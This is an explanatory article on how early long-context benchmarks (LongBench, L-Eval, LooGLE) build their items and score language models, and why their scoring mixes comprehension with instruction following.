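# LongBench, L-Eval and LooGLE: how early long-context benchmarks score language models, and what they miss about instruction following

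## What long-context benchmarks test, and the claim that they miss instruction following

A long-context benchmark tests language models on long inputs, such as novels, government reports or meeting transcripts. The model receives each input with a request about it, and a program, a person or another model scores the response. Three such benchmarks, L-Eval, LongBench and LooGLE, appeared between July and November 2023 and set the pattern for later ones. In January 2024, nine researchers, seven of whom had worked on LongBench, argued that all three fail to test instruction following, which users care about. The appendix of their paper gives an example.

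Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, describe a way of training models to handle requests about long texts. They gave three of their own models the text of the paper with the request "Use rap to tell about this paper", after removing the abstract, conclusion and limitations so that no model could copy a ready-made summary. The smallest model, with 6 billion parameters, produced a numbered outline of the paper's data, training method and evaluation. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote a paragraph in plain prose. Bai and colleagues thought both were good summaries, but neither was a rap. Only the 13-billion-parameter model wrote verses, starting with "Yo, listen up". Bai and colleagues judged that these had the right form but did not rhyme, which is fair because the rhymes stop after "spit" and "flip" in the first two lines.

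Comprehension, instruction following and human preference are three different things. Comprehension means finding, combining and reasoning over what the long input says, and all three models showed a fair amount of it. Instruction following means doing what the request asks, including its demands on task, form, length and scope, and two of the three models failed to do this. Human preference means which response people judge better for the request. A rap that rhymes and a rap that doesn't both follow the instruction, but most people would presumably pick the one that rhymes.

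The same appendix also contains the opposite failure, in which a model keeps to the requested form but misreports the document. Asked to review the paper as a professional reviewer would, the 6-billion-parameter model listed strengths and weaknesses. One of the weaknesses it listed was that the paper lacked a thorough comparison of performance on short and long tasks over the course of training, but the paper has a section and a graph on that. Two requests about one paper cannot show how often either failure happens, but they do show that a test of one ability may be a poor measure of the other.

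### Some terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model studied in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) splits "Trocadero" into the tokens "Tro", "cade" and "ro". A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. GPT-2, from 2019, had a window of 1,024 tokens, and the version of GPT-4 that researchers were testing in the spring of 2023 had one of 8,192. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest windows at 10 million tokens.

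A base model has learned only to continue text, while a chat model has also been trained to respond to requests. The rapping model went through both stages. Bai and colleagues started from Llama-2-13B, a base model with a window of about 4,000 tokens, and extended the window to 64,000 by changing how the model encodes each token's position and training it on more text. The result was still a base model. They then turned it into a chat model by training it on pairs of requests and responses, counting only its errors on the response tokens. The difference between base and chat models matters for testing because a base model given a document and a question may just continue the document.

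*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) defines each test item as an input *I*, a context *C* and an answer *A*. In a question-answering task, *I* is the question, *C* the document and *A* the answer. *I* and *A* are usually short, while *C* runs to thousands of tokens. Scoring compares the model's response with *A*, the reference answer. A closed-ended task, such as a multiple-choice question, has one checkable answer, so a program can require an exact match. Many different responses are acceptable in an open-ended task, such as a summary. Programs have usually scored these responses by overlap, which counts the words or word sequences shared with the reference answer.

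### Perplexity

Before there were suites of this kind, researchers mostly judged long-context models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Take a text of *N* tokens, and let *p*₁ be the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes first, *p*₂ the probability it gives to the second in view of the first, and so on to the end. Perplexity is then

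$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

or, in words, one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The measure is cheap, since any long text will do and nobody has to write questions or reference answers.

Most tokens are easy to predict from the few sentences before them. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) found that a language model of that period used about 200 tokens of context on average and ignored word order more than 50 tokens back. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on novels and other books with a newer model that accepted about 8,000 tokens. Its perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of preceding text. Shuffling the words of the distant text, or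 replacing that text, hardly changed overall perplexity. Distant text did help the model predict some tokens, such as a name last mentioned thousands of tokens earlier.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it hides gains on the few that depend on distant text. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on something far back, and a better model gives each of those tokens ten times the probability that a worse model does. If the models are otherwise equal, the better model's perplexity is only about 2.3 percent lower, even though those tokens may be the ones needed to answer a question about the document.

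*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) later compared models with long windows against LLaMA2, whose window is 4,096 tokens. LLaMA2 had comparable perplexity although it could not handle the long texts, and perplexity did not track results on most of the question-answering and summarization tasks. Perplexity does still detect outright failure. In the tests for *Giraffe* (2023), it rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could handle at all, but within that length it was a poor guide to which model used the text better.

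### Synthetic retrieval

An obvious remedy was to plant a fact in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. In *Landmark Attention*, Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) hid a random number between 1 and 50,000, the "pass key", in filler that repeats a few sentences such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The prompt ends with "The pass key is", and the answer counts as correct if the first whole number the model then writes is the pass key. LLaMA 7B, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, found the key in texts up to slightly longer than that, then failed completely. After Mohtashami and Jaggi retrained it with their method, it still found the key in texts of over 32,000 tokens.

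Passkey tests catch failures that perplexity misses. *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024) reports that a version of the model Mistral that attends only to a sliding window of recent text kept a low perplexity on long inputs but could find the key only when it lay inside that window. A similar test for chat models asks them to name a topic from early in a long conversation. Li, Shao and colleagues used their retrieval tests in *How Long Can Context Length of Open-Source LLMs truly Promise?* and found that many open models fell short of the context length their makers had promised.

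*💯-LongBench* (2025) points out that the planted string in a passkey test has no connection in meaning to the padding around it, which is seldom true of a fact in a real report. The test also requires very little instruction following. The prompt breaks off just before the number, so even a base model can succeed by continuing the sentence.

### Collections of real documents

A parallel line of work used documents that people had written for other purposes. It began before the passkey test, partly in reaction to *Long Range Arena* (2020), a common test for new model designs that mixed synthetic and real tasks. Only two of that suite's datasets contained natural language, and it fed those texts to the model byte by byte and cut them off at 4,000 bytes, less than 1,000 words.

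*SCROLLS* (2022) instead used seven existing datasets with naturally long texts, including government reports, TV scripts, meeting transcripts, stories and contracts. It favored tasks that require combining information from different parts of the text. Automatic scoring measured overlap with the reference answer for summaries and free-form questions, and exact match for multiple choice and classification. Developers trained a separate copy of their model on each dataset, so the model could learn the expected length and style of an answer from thousands of examples, without being told.

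That arrangement made less sense once people began to use one general model for many tasks. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) therefore dropped the training data, kept six of the seven datasets and added four more. Each prompt now had to state the task and the answer format, so the suite also tested instruction following, though its declared subject was still understanding.

An early word-overlap comparison of Claude and GPT-4 mixed comprehension with instruction following. The models answered questions about novels and film scripts, and the prompt asked for a single phrase if possible. Claude scored 32.6 and GPT-4 scored 27.6. Shaham and colleagues then read a sample of 100 answers, ignoring their form, and found that GPT-4 was right more often. In a sample of 200, Claude had kept to the requested form 191 times and GPT-4 only 71 times. GPT-4 tended to write full sentences,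 and the extra words lowered its score. As a measure of comprehension, the overlap score therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The next three suites were each designed to address shortcomings in existing benchmarks. An, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *L-Eval*, objected that older datasets contained many faulty or unanswerable questions, and that nobody had checked whether overlap scores agree with human judgement when models answer long-input questions without task-specific training. LongBench, released in August, was designed to cover a wider range of tasks than ZeroSCROLLS or L-Eval, in Chinese as well as English. It uses fully automatic scoring because long inputs make both human grading and paid model access expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LooGLE*, thought the documents in earlier suites were too short and often so old that models might have seen them in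 training, and that too many questions could be answered from a single passage. Their own documents all date from after 2022 and average 19,367 words, compared with roughly 8,000 by their count in LongBench and L-Eval.

Most of these complaints concern comprehension: whether the text is long enough, whether it is new to the model, and whether the question requires reading all of it. An and colleagues pressed the one exception, which concerns scoring.

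### The two charges

LongAlign names all three suites and argues that they "do not focus on assessing" models' "instruction-following capability under long context". It also argues that, because the suites rely on automatic metrics, they give a limited view of chat models' "longer and more diverse outputs to real-world queries" and of how well those outputs fit human preference. Bai and colleagues introduced LongBench-Chat, a test built from long user queries, to address both problems.

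Either charge could hold without the other. Suppose a suite included the rap request, which requires following an instruction, but scored responses by their overlap with a stored prose summary. The two models that ignored the instruction would probably score higher than the one that rapped, since their wording is closer to the reference. If people instead graded every response in a suite made up only of plain factual questions, the scores would reflect human judgement but still reveal little about whether a model can follow a difficult instruction after reading 50,000 tokens.

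The two charges therefore need separate tests. Testing the first means checking what the requests demand beyond a correct answer, and whether a response that ignores those demands loses points. The word "focus" matters in this charge because a suite can test instruction following by accident, as ZeroSCROLLS did. Testing the second means comparing automatic scores with people's judgements of the same responses, especially long ones.

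In the second charge, Bai and colleagues evidently use "automatic metric" to mean a formula that compares words. If the term covered any score produced without a person, the charge would also apply to LongBench-Chat, which GPT-4 grades. When they ran their own models on LongBench, they replaced its overlap scores with GPT-4 ratings because, they said, chat models typically write longer responses. Under that definition, the charge applies to a suite only to the extent that it relies on such formulas, which has to be checked separately for each of the three.

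## The documents, questions and reference answers in LongBench, L-Eval and LooGLE

Every item in the three suites consists of a long text, a request about it and a reference answer for scoring. Bai and colleagues took most of the material in *LongBench* from older datasets. An and colleagues also reused older datasets for L-Eval, but they checked the items by hand and repaired or removed the faulty ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced LooGLE in *Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?*, collected recent documents and created nearly all the questions from scratch, most of them with a language model.

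| | LongBench | L-Eval | LooGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,750 items in 21 datasets, in English and Chinese | 2,197 items on 508 documents, in 20 sub-tasks | 6,448 items on 776 documents, in 7 tasks |
| Length of input | Average 6,711 words (English) or 13,386 characters (Chinese) | Sub-task averages from 3,905 to 62,335 tokens; longest input 210,541 tokens | Average 19,367 words; shortest 10,204, longest 197,977 |
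| Sources | Wikipedia, stories, papers, government reports, meetings, news, web searches, code | Lectures, novels, science fiction, contracts, earnings calls, papers, meetings, hotel reviews, code | Scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, film and TV scripts |
| Task types | Questions on one or several documents, summaries, learning from examples, synthetic tasks, code completion | Multiple choice, true or false, math, code output, questions, summaries, paper writing and reviewing | Questions with nearby or scattered evidence, filling in names, ordering events, summaries |
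| Newly written | 950 items (20%), including 350 with questions written by hand | 378 items (17%), in four new sub-tasks | 5,932 items (92%), including 1,101 written by hand |

An and colleagues give their total only as "over 2,000"; 2,197 is the sum of their sub-task counts. Their share of new material is somewhat higher than the table suggests, because they wrote new instructions for some of the older datasets.

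### How the inputs became long

Each LongBench item has an input *I*, a context *C* and an answer *A*, whose contents vary considerably. For a government report, *C* is the report, *A* is a human-written summary, and *I* is empty because every report comes with the same request. *I* is empty in five of the 21 datasets, and those five hold 1,300 items in total. In code completion, *A* is the next line of a program.

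Bai and colleagues used six existing datasets unchanged, adapted ten and created five. The adapted ones often had short inputs originally. For HotpotQA, for instance, people read two related Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions that require a fact from each. For a question about where a film's director was born, one paragraph might name the director and the other give the birthplace. The original dataset supplies these two paragraphs along with several distracting ones.

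To turn this into a long-context item, Bai and colleagues replaced the paragraphs with the complete Wikipedia passages that contain them. They started with the passages that hold the evidence, added distracting passages until the text reached a maximum length, and shuffled them all. The resulting inputs average 9,151 words. The question and reference answer are unchanged and the reasoning still takes two steps, but the two facts are harder to find. They padded DuReader, a Chinese dataset of search-engine questions, more crudely, giving each question 20 documents, some related to it and the rest picked arbitrarily from the whole collection.

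In other items, the long input is a series of solved examples rather than a document. TREC is a dataset of questions to sort into 50 types, such as questions about a date or a place. LongBench's version puts 100 to 600 already sorted questions before the one to be sorted. A longer input can make this task easier because it contains more examples to learn from. In a version of LongBench with a more even spread of input lengths, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, an OpenAI model with a window of 16,000 tokens, sorted 57.7 percent of the questions correctly when the input was under 4,000 words and 75.3 percent when it was over 8,000. Its average score across all tasks in that version fell by about 17 percent between those lengths. An and colleagues built a similar task from school math problems, with 16 worked solutions before each problem. Increasing the number of solutions from 8 to 16 raised the model's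 accuracy from 79 to 84 percent.

L-Eval also lengthens some inputs by joining related texts. Some combine all the lectures from one practice test for TOEFL, an English exam, and others combine the video subtitles from one week of an online course. These combinations are more natural than HotpotQA's, since a student might well have to study a week of lectures together.

Li and colleagues avoided padding by choosing documents that were already long. They drew papers at random from a pool of 10,000 preprints, removed the reference lists and kept the papers that still had at least 10,000 words, which left 516. They added 105 Wikipedia articles and 155 film and TV scripts. They considered books but left them out because most suitable ones were under copyright.

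### Who wrote the questions, and who checked them

People wrote the questions in only two of LongBench's five new datasets, the English and Chinese versions of MultiFieldQA. The documents in these two include court rulings, government reports, encyclopedia articles and academic papers. Three doctoral students wrote one question and answer for each document. Their guidelines called for clear, varied questions, some requiring several steps of reasoning, with "definitive and relatively short answers" and evidence scattered randomly over the text. The students checked one another's answers and found no errors.

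The students took about five minutes to write an item, but the English documents average 4,559 words, which take most people well over 15 minutes to read. The students presumably wrote many of the questions from one part of a document, so answering these questions probably doesn't require the rest.

The other three new datasets were generated by programs. Two are the English and Chinese versions of PassageRetrieval, in which the tested model gets 30 passages and a summary of one of them, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and has to identify the summarized passage. In the third, PassageCount, the model has to count the different passages in a shuffled collection that contains repeats. The count has no practical use, but getting it right requires comparing passages across the whole input. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k answered correctly 4.5 percent of the time.

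An and colleagues trusted older datasets less. In NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, they found questions whose main character did not appear in the document. In Qasper, which asks about research papers, they found identical questions with contradictory answers. To find such errors in long documents, they gave each document and question to a version of Anthropic's Claude with a 100,000-token window and prompted it for an answer and an explanation. If the output differed greatly from the reference answer, or indicated that the text did not contain the answer, they corrected or removed the item.

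This filter catches an error only when Claude disagrees with the reference, so it may miss errors that both share. It could also bias the results, because An and colleagues later tested Claude on the finished suite. Removing questions that Claude got wrong would raise its score, whereas correcting a faulty reference answer would be fair to every model. An and colleagues don't report how many items they removed or corrected, so the size of this effect is unknown.

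The most careful procedure produced LooGLE's 1,101 hand-written items. Li and colleagues sampled 140 Wikipedia articles and scripts and recruited university students to write five to ten questions on each, without help from ChatGPT or similar tools. Two students worked on each document without knowing who the other was:

1. The questioner read the document, wrote the questions and answers, and marked the passages that supported each answer.
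2. The answerer saw only the document and the questions. This student answered them independently and flagged any that were unclear or had no definite answer.
3. The questioner revised the flagged questions and combined the two sets of answers into final ones.

The first step produced 1,137 question-answer pairs. The answerers flagged 206, and 1,101 pairs remained after revision. Li and colleagues report an "inter-annotator agreement rate" of 81.88 percent, which is the share of pairs that were not flagged (931 of 1,137). The rate seems to measure how often the answerer accepted the question, which is a weaker kind of agreement than both students giving the same answer.

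The guidelines recommended that the earliest and latest pieces of evidence for an answer lie at least 5,000 words apart. One question, on an article about Barcelona's urban planning, asks how much the city's population grew between the end of the 19th century and 1970. The article gives the earlier population (400,000) about 5,500 words in and the later one (1,745,142) more than 7,600 words after that. The reference answer is the difference, 1,345,142. Other questions require putting events in order, collecting facts from several places or drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't state.

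Most of LooGLE took less manual work to create. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k wrote 1,951 questions from short segments of the Wikipedia articles, and people then reviewed the questions. For another 2,880 items, the same model summarized segments of scripts, and a program blanked out up to five names in each summary for the tested model to fill in. For the remaining 516 items, the tested model summarizes a paper, and the paper's abstract serves as the reference answer.

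### Whether the model needs the document

To test whether models could answer from memory, Bai and colleagues gave three models the questions from LongBench's eight question-answering datasets without the documents. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the reference answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 31.7 without the documents and 51.6 with them on HotpotQA, and 28.9 and 37.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Both datasets draw on Wikipedia, and Bai and colleagues think the high scores without documents come from Wikipedia's presence in most models' training data. The gap was much wider on the newly written MultiFieldQA, where the documents raised the model's score from 15.7 to 52.3 in English and from 10.9 to 61.2 in Chinese.

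GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k may not have memorized three fifths of what it got right on HotpotQA, since overlap scores give partial credit and a model can sometimes guess. Still, its score of 51.6 is a poor measure of how well the model answers from the passages. The problem was worse for Llama2-7B-chat, which scored 25.5 without the passages and 25.4 with them. Those scores are no evidence that it used the passages at all. Its context window was only about 4,000 tokens, so much of the text didn't fit.

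Bai and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two scores as a measure of long-context understanding. This would remove some of the credit for memory, but it would also penalize models for knowing more. A model that already knew every answer would gain nothing from the passages, however well it could read. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored higher with the passages than the open model ChatGLM2-6B-32k. But it gained only 19.9 points from them, compared with 28.1 for ChatGLM2-6B-32k, because it started from a higher score.

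An and colleagues instead wrote questions that models could not answer from memory. For a task called CodeU, they took functions from NumPy, a widely used Python library, and replaced their names with labels such as "Op1" and "Op2". They also wrote more than 100 functions for handling text. The model has to work out what a program prints, and the programs average about 31,600 tokens. It must find the call and the definition of each function involved, then follow the computation. GPT-4-32k, the best model they tested in 2023, gave the right output in 25.55 percent of cases.

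Another of their tasks, SFiction, contains true-or-false questions about science fiction stories in which the facts differ from real-world facts. For example, the statement "We cannot get to the centre of the Earth" is false in the story but true in the real world, and the task includes a question about each. The final score averages accuracy on the two kinds of question. An and colleagues added the real-world questions because open models were so prone to false statements that they did well on the fictional ones for the wrong reason.

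SFiction tests instruction following as well as comprehension, though An and colleagues present it as a test of loyalty to the document. The two versions of a question differ only in which world the answer should come from, so a model that ignores that instruction gets one of them wrong. But the task has only 64 questions on seven stories, and guessing scores 50 percent on average. It did little to distinguish GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k from three much weaker open models, since all four scored 64.84 percent.

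For LooGLE, Li and colleagues chose recent documents so that most models of 2023 would not have seen them in training. The papers date from January 2022 to April 2023, and the scripts and Wikipedia articles come from the same period. But recent documents can contain old facts. LooGLE includes questions about who was charged with the murder of Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, and about the nickname of the 18th century (the Age of Enlightenment). A model could answer either without the article. Li and colleagues report no test with the documents withheld, so it is hard to know how common such questions are.

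LooGLE's documents are no longer new. Models trained on web pages collected after mid-2023, including the models of 2026, may have had all of them in their training data. Li and colleagues anticipated this and published their collection process so that others could rebuild the suite with newer texts, possibly every year.

Even when a model needs the document to answer a question, it may need only a small part of it. Bai and colleagues used a search program to pick the seven 200-word chunks of each document that best matched the question, and gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k only those chunks, about 1,400 words in total. The model averaged 39.9 across the eight question-answering datasets, compared with 40.7 when it received the whole input. The small difference supports the complaint that many questions in the earlier suites require only a passage or two.

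In a similar experiment, LooGLE's hand-written questions were harder to answer from retrieved passages. GPT-4 graded 54 percent of GPT-4-32k's answers as correct when the model received the document, cut to fit its context window, and 28 percent when it received retrieved passages instead. Li and colleagues used a weaker search method for this comparison than for their main results, which may account for some of the drop. The rest of the drop is consistent with the 5,000-word guideline, since a search that finds one piece of evidence can easily miss another far away.

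On LooGLE's task of summarizing scientific papers, GPT-4-32k received almost the same grade whether it saw 8,000 tokens of a paper or 32,000. Li and colleagues shortened the papers by cutting out the middle, and they point out that the remaining introduction and conclusion already contain the main points. Summarizing a 17,000-word paper in the style of an abstract therefore doesn't take much long-range reading.

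### What the requests ask for

The first of *LongAlign*'s two criticisms, that the suites don't focus on instruction following, concerns the requests. The following breakdown sorts all 13,395 items by the kind of response they call for.

| Response requested | LongBench | L-Eval | LooGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, such as a fact, label, option, number, name or line of code | 3,750 (79%) | 1,811 (82%) | 5,932 (92%) |
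| General summary | 800 (17%) | 50 (2%) | 516 (8%) |
| Longer text that depends on a specific query or task | 200 (4%) | 336 (15%) | 0 |

Some items are hard to classify. L-Eval's contract questions can require a whole clause as the answer, and some of LooGLE's hand-written answers list several points. Reclassifying these items would change the percentages somewhat, but short answers and general summaries would still make up the great majority.

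The requests are also repetitive. LongBench uses one fixed prompt for each dataset, so its 4,750 items share 21 instructions, apart from the questions and queries inserted into them. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MiniLongBench*, chose 237 of the items and found that scores on these ranked models in nearly the same order as the full suite, with a rank correlation of 0.95, or 0.97 after a statistical adjustment. Part of the reason may be that the more than 60 models they compared ranged from the first LLaMA, with a context window of 2,000 tokens, to DeepSeek-V3, with 128,000, and models that far apart are easy to rank with few items.

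Some of this uniformity arises because most of LongBench and much of L-Eval come from datasets that researchers built to test reading or summarization, often before chat models existed. Those researchers had no reason to include a request such as "explain this to a new employee".

The need for gradable answers explains more of this, because it also shaped the new questions. Bai and colleagues wanted definite answers "for ease of automated evaluation". An and colleagues included more closed-ended tasks than the other suites had because they considered scores on open-ended tasks less fair. Li and colleagues told their students that answers had to be deterministic and objective, which ruled out open-ended questions. They also instructed GPT-3.5 to keep its questions and answers as short as possible.

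LooGLE's revision process would exclude a request to turn a paper into a rap. The questioner would write one rap as the reference answer, and the answerer, who can't see it, would write another. Both might be excellent, but they would share hardly a line, so the questioner couldn't combine them into one correct answer. The answerer would have to flag the request as lacking a definite answer. The process would also exclude requests to explain a contract to a tenant or to say which of a report's recommendations is the weakest. All these requests allow many good responses because they involve form, audience or judgment.

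The benchmarks could have tested whether models follow formatting instructions. A program can check whether a response is valid JSON, a standard data format, or has exactly three paragraphs, without any reference answer. LooGLE's fill-in-the-name task does require JSON, but the format is there to make the names easy to extract, and it is the same for all 2,880 items.

The rules did not keep out every request for judgment. One hand-written LooGLE question is "Which event is the turning point in the whole story of the script?" The reference answer is a character's election as mayor. A system that Li and colleagues tested chose a scene in which one character gives another some military identity tags, and explained how this changes their relationship. The reference may be the better choice, but readers could reasonably disagree. The item treats an interpretation as a fact, so it penalizes a response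 that may be just as well supported.

Bai and colleagues wanted LongBench to measure how models handle long contexts "regardless of their instruction-following capabilities", and they list the influence of instruction following on its scores as a limitation. The first charge against LongBench therefore describes a deliberate choice. Its 2025 successor, *LongBench v2*, went further toward answers that are easy to grade by making every question multiple choice. It has 503 difficult questions on texts of up to 2 million words.

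The main exceptions are in L-Eval. For 20 research papers, An and colleagues ask the model to write the abstract, to summarize related work while covering a given list of papers, and to write a review with suggestions and questions for the authors. The list is a true constraint, since a fluent summary that omits some of the papers does not meet the request. The review calls for judgment, much like the request in *LongAlign* for a professional review.

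In another 120 items, the model receives a large set of hotel reviews, drawn from a dataset with 100 for each hotel, and must summarize either the guests' general impressions or one aspect, such as food, location or cleanliness. A summary about cleanliness has to leave out much that would belong in a general one. An and colleagues wrote the requests with the help of GPT-4 and varied the wording so that developers could not tune a model to one phrasing.

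L-Eval and LongBench also include items from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with specific queries. One query asks what the participants agreed about sample transcripts. An and colleagues observed that open models did better at plain requests to summarize a document than at query-based tasks like these, where misunderstanding the instruction can badly lower the score. This suggests that the query-based items test something that plain summary requests do not.

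They are too few to affect a suite's results much. The hotel and paper tasks make up 180 of L-Eval's 2,197 items, and only 20 of those ask for a review. Some other L-Eval requests look like exceptions but aren't. One gives the model the role of a participant in a company's earnings call and another the role of a patent examiner, but the reference answers are an ordinary factual answer and an ordinary summary, so a model could ignore the role without scoring lower.

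The reference answers for the paper-review task are human-written reviews selected for being helpful. Two competent reviewers of the same paper often raise different points, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly and still produce a review that has little in common with the reference, a problem the short questions avoid.

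## Exact match and multiple choice

Exact match suits requests that, unlike a paper review, have a single right answer. A program extracts the answer from the model's response, compares it with the reference answer, and gives credit only if the two are equal. For *N* items, with *a*ᵢ as the reference answer to item *i* and *â*ᵢ as the extracted one, the score is

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_i = a_i\right]$$

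The bracketed term is 1 when the answers are equal and 0 otherwise, so the score is the percentage of correct answers. In multiple choice, both answers are letters, so there is little doubt about whether they are equal.

### Where the three suites use it

LongBench relies least on exact match. It uses the method for passage counting and passage retrieval, which both ask for a number and together make up 13 percent of its items.

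Seven of L-Eval's tasks, containing 48 percent of its items, are closed-ended. Three are multiple-choice tests on lectures and stories, and one consists of true-or-false questions about science fiction. In the other three, the model must give the solution to a math problem, the output of a program, or the second or third topic of a long conversation. An and colleagues score each of these tasks out of 100, with equal points for every question.

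L-Eval makes an exception to exact match for questions about online courses, which can have several correct options. One question asks which actions help someone adapt to a new team's way of communicating, and the reference answer is "ABC". A model that misses one of the three gets a quarter of the credit instead of none.

The overall score gives each task equal weight and excludes topic retrieval. A question in the 90-question program-output task therefore counts about three times as much as one in the 269-question English exam. In 2023, GPT-4-32k averaged 73.11, Claude 65.97, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k 60.73 and the best open model 43.46.

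Some of the weaker models did worse than chance. The first LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, scored 35.15 on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would give about 50. Many of its responses probably contained no answer that the program could recognize as true or false, as one might expect of a base model, since poor reading alone would hardly produce such a low score. Even an exam score therefore reflects a small amount of instruction following, because a model has to give the kind of answer requested to get a question right.

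### A name in JSON

The same mixture is easier to see in LooGLE's fill-in-the-name task, also called a cloze task, which accounts for 45 percent of the suite's items. One item uses the script of a film called *Wildfire*. The tested model receives the following, in this order:

1. An instruction to identify the missing people, places or organizations and to answer in JSON, with an example.
2. The script, shortened if it exceeds the model's context window.
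3. A summary of one segment with three names blanked out, followed by the question "What are the masked entities?"

In the summary, the first missing name belongs to a woman who sings and dances to "Opposites Attract" while she tries to fix her old car. The second belongs to a seven-year-old mute girl who runs to school, and the third to a fireman who talks to a class about fire safety. Apart from the angle brackets that LooGLE puts around each label, the reference answer is:

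```
{"mask-0": "Merribelle", "mask-1": "Lu", "mask-2": "Josh"}
```

GPT4-32k gave exactly this answer. The item is easier than it looks because the program that blanked out the names missed some mentions of the girl in later sentences of the summary. Those sentences call her Lu, so a model could fill in that name without the script.

The next table shows how a strict program, one that reads only JSON and accepts only identical names, would score four possible responses.

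| Response | Names the right people? | Valid JSON? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | All three | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but with "Fireman Josh" | All three | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| The same, but with "Mrs. Consuelos", the teacher, in place of Josh | Two | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| "The woman is Merribelle, the girl is Lu and the fireman is Josh." | All three | No | 0 of 3 |

The second and third responses receive the same credit, although only the second identifies the fireman correctly. The fourth receives no credit despite showing perfect comprehension. Another LooGLE item has "the Big Buy" as its reference answer, so under strict equality a model would lose credit for leaving out "the".

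Li and colleagues therefore also report a partial match, which accepts names that are similar but not identical. GPT4-32k scored 70.5 on exact match and 80.81 on partial match. The roughly ten-point difference comes from near misses, which may be the right name in a different form or a wrong name that looks similar. For example, one of LooGLE's scripts has two different characters called Tye and Tye Sr., and fuzzy matching could easily accept one for the other.

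Partial match does not solve the problem of the fourth response either. Let *f* be the share of responses in a form that the program can read, and *c* the share of correct answers among those. The exact-match score is then

$$\mathrm{EM} = 100 \cdot f \cdot c$$

An exact-match score doesn't distinguish comprehension errors from failures to follow instructions. If a task asks for names in JSON, a model that always writes valid JSON but gets 30 percent of the names wrong scores 70. A model that gets every name right but fails to use JSON 30 percent of the time also scores 70.

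This matters most for the open model ChatGLM2-6B-32k, which scored 0.05 on exact match and 0.98 on partial match. Its whole response to the *Wildfire* item was "* Mask", which contains neither a name nor JSON. Another open model, RWKV-4-14B-pile, wrote that the masked elements represent the four seasons. Neither response is an attempt at the task, so neither shows whether the model had understood the script.

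ChatGLM2-6B-32k could read to some extent. GPT-4 accepted about 24 percent of its answers to LooGLE's short questions, and it scored 55 percent on L-Eval's English exam. Its near-zero score on names is therefore probably due in large part to a failure to understand or follow the request. The instruction comes before the script, so the model may have had to keep track of it across tens of thousands of tokens, and LongAlign's first criticism concerns this ability. LooGLE's cloze task tests the ability but includes the result in a comprehension score. Reporting *f* separately would have revealed it, and Li and colleagues did report the share of non-standard outputs for another task, putting events in order.

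The example in the prompt may have made things slightly worse. As printed in the paper, it has a misplaced quotation mark and isn't valid JSON, so a model that copied its form exactly would have broken the prompt's instruction.

### Why benchmark builders prefer closed answers

Despite these flaws, closed answers cost almost nothing to score, even for thousands of responses, because scoring only requires comparing two short strings. In 2023, An and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-4 grade four of L-Eval's open-ended datasets at about $100, and considered it unaffordable to grade all of the open-ended questions this way.

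The scores are also reproducible. Anyone who runs the same scoring program on the same responses and reference answers will get the same score, whereas a company may change or withdraw a grader model. The tested model can still give different responses when it is run again, but the scoring adds no variation.

The third advantage is freedom from grader bias, since an answer like "B" has no length or detail to sway a grader. L-Eval notes that model graders tend to favor long, detailed answers, and that this gets worse when the grader can't see the document to check the details.

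Multiple choice adds some protection against the problem with names. If the *Wildfire* item had listed four firemen labeled A to D, the difference between "Josh" and "Fireman Josh" would not have mattered. The price is that models can guess. With *k* options, a model that either knows the answer or picks at random will have an expected score of *s*, from which one can estimate the share it knows:

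$$\text{share known} = \frac{s - 100/k}{100 - 100/k}$$

With four options, a score of 50 corresponds to knowing a third of the answers.

### Later suites

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about texts that include documents, conversations and code. Even human experts, given 15 minutes per question, got only 53.7 percent right. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 57.7 percent. By the formula above, that corresponds to answering about 44 percent of the questions correctly without guessing.

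*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also moved to closed answers. It has 1,934 questions on court cases, company reports, game records and code, with inputs of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. Two of the five researchers had worked on the first LooGLE, and their comparison of benchmarks credits LooGLE v2, but not the original, with robust evaluation.

One of its legal tasks is a new version of the fill-in-the-name task. The program removes a citation from a court case, such as a reference to *Porter v. Nussle*, and the model has to choose the missing case from a collection in the input. It answers with a label such as "CASE_4", so it can't lose credit for writing the case's name differently.

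Other tasks have a fixed correct answer but don't require an exact match. For a financial ratio, any number within 5 percent of the reference counts as correct. In another task, the model compares two versions of a large program and lists the files that changed. The score is the number of files that appear in both the model's list and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. If three files changed and the model lists two of them plus a wrong one, it scores 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, whereas exact match would give it zero.

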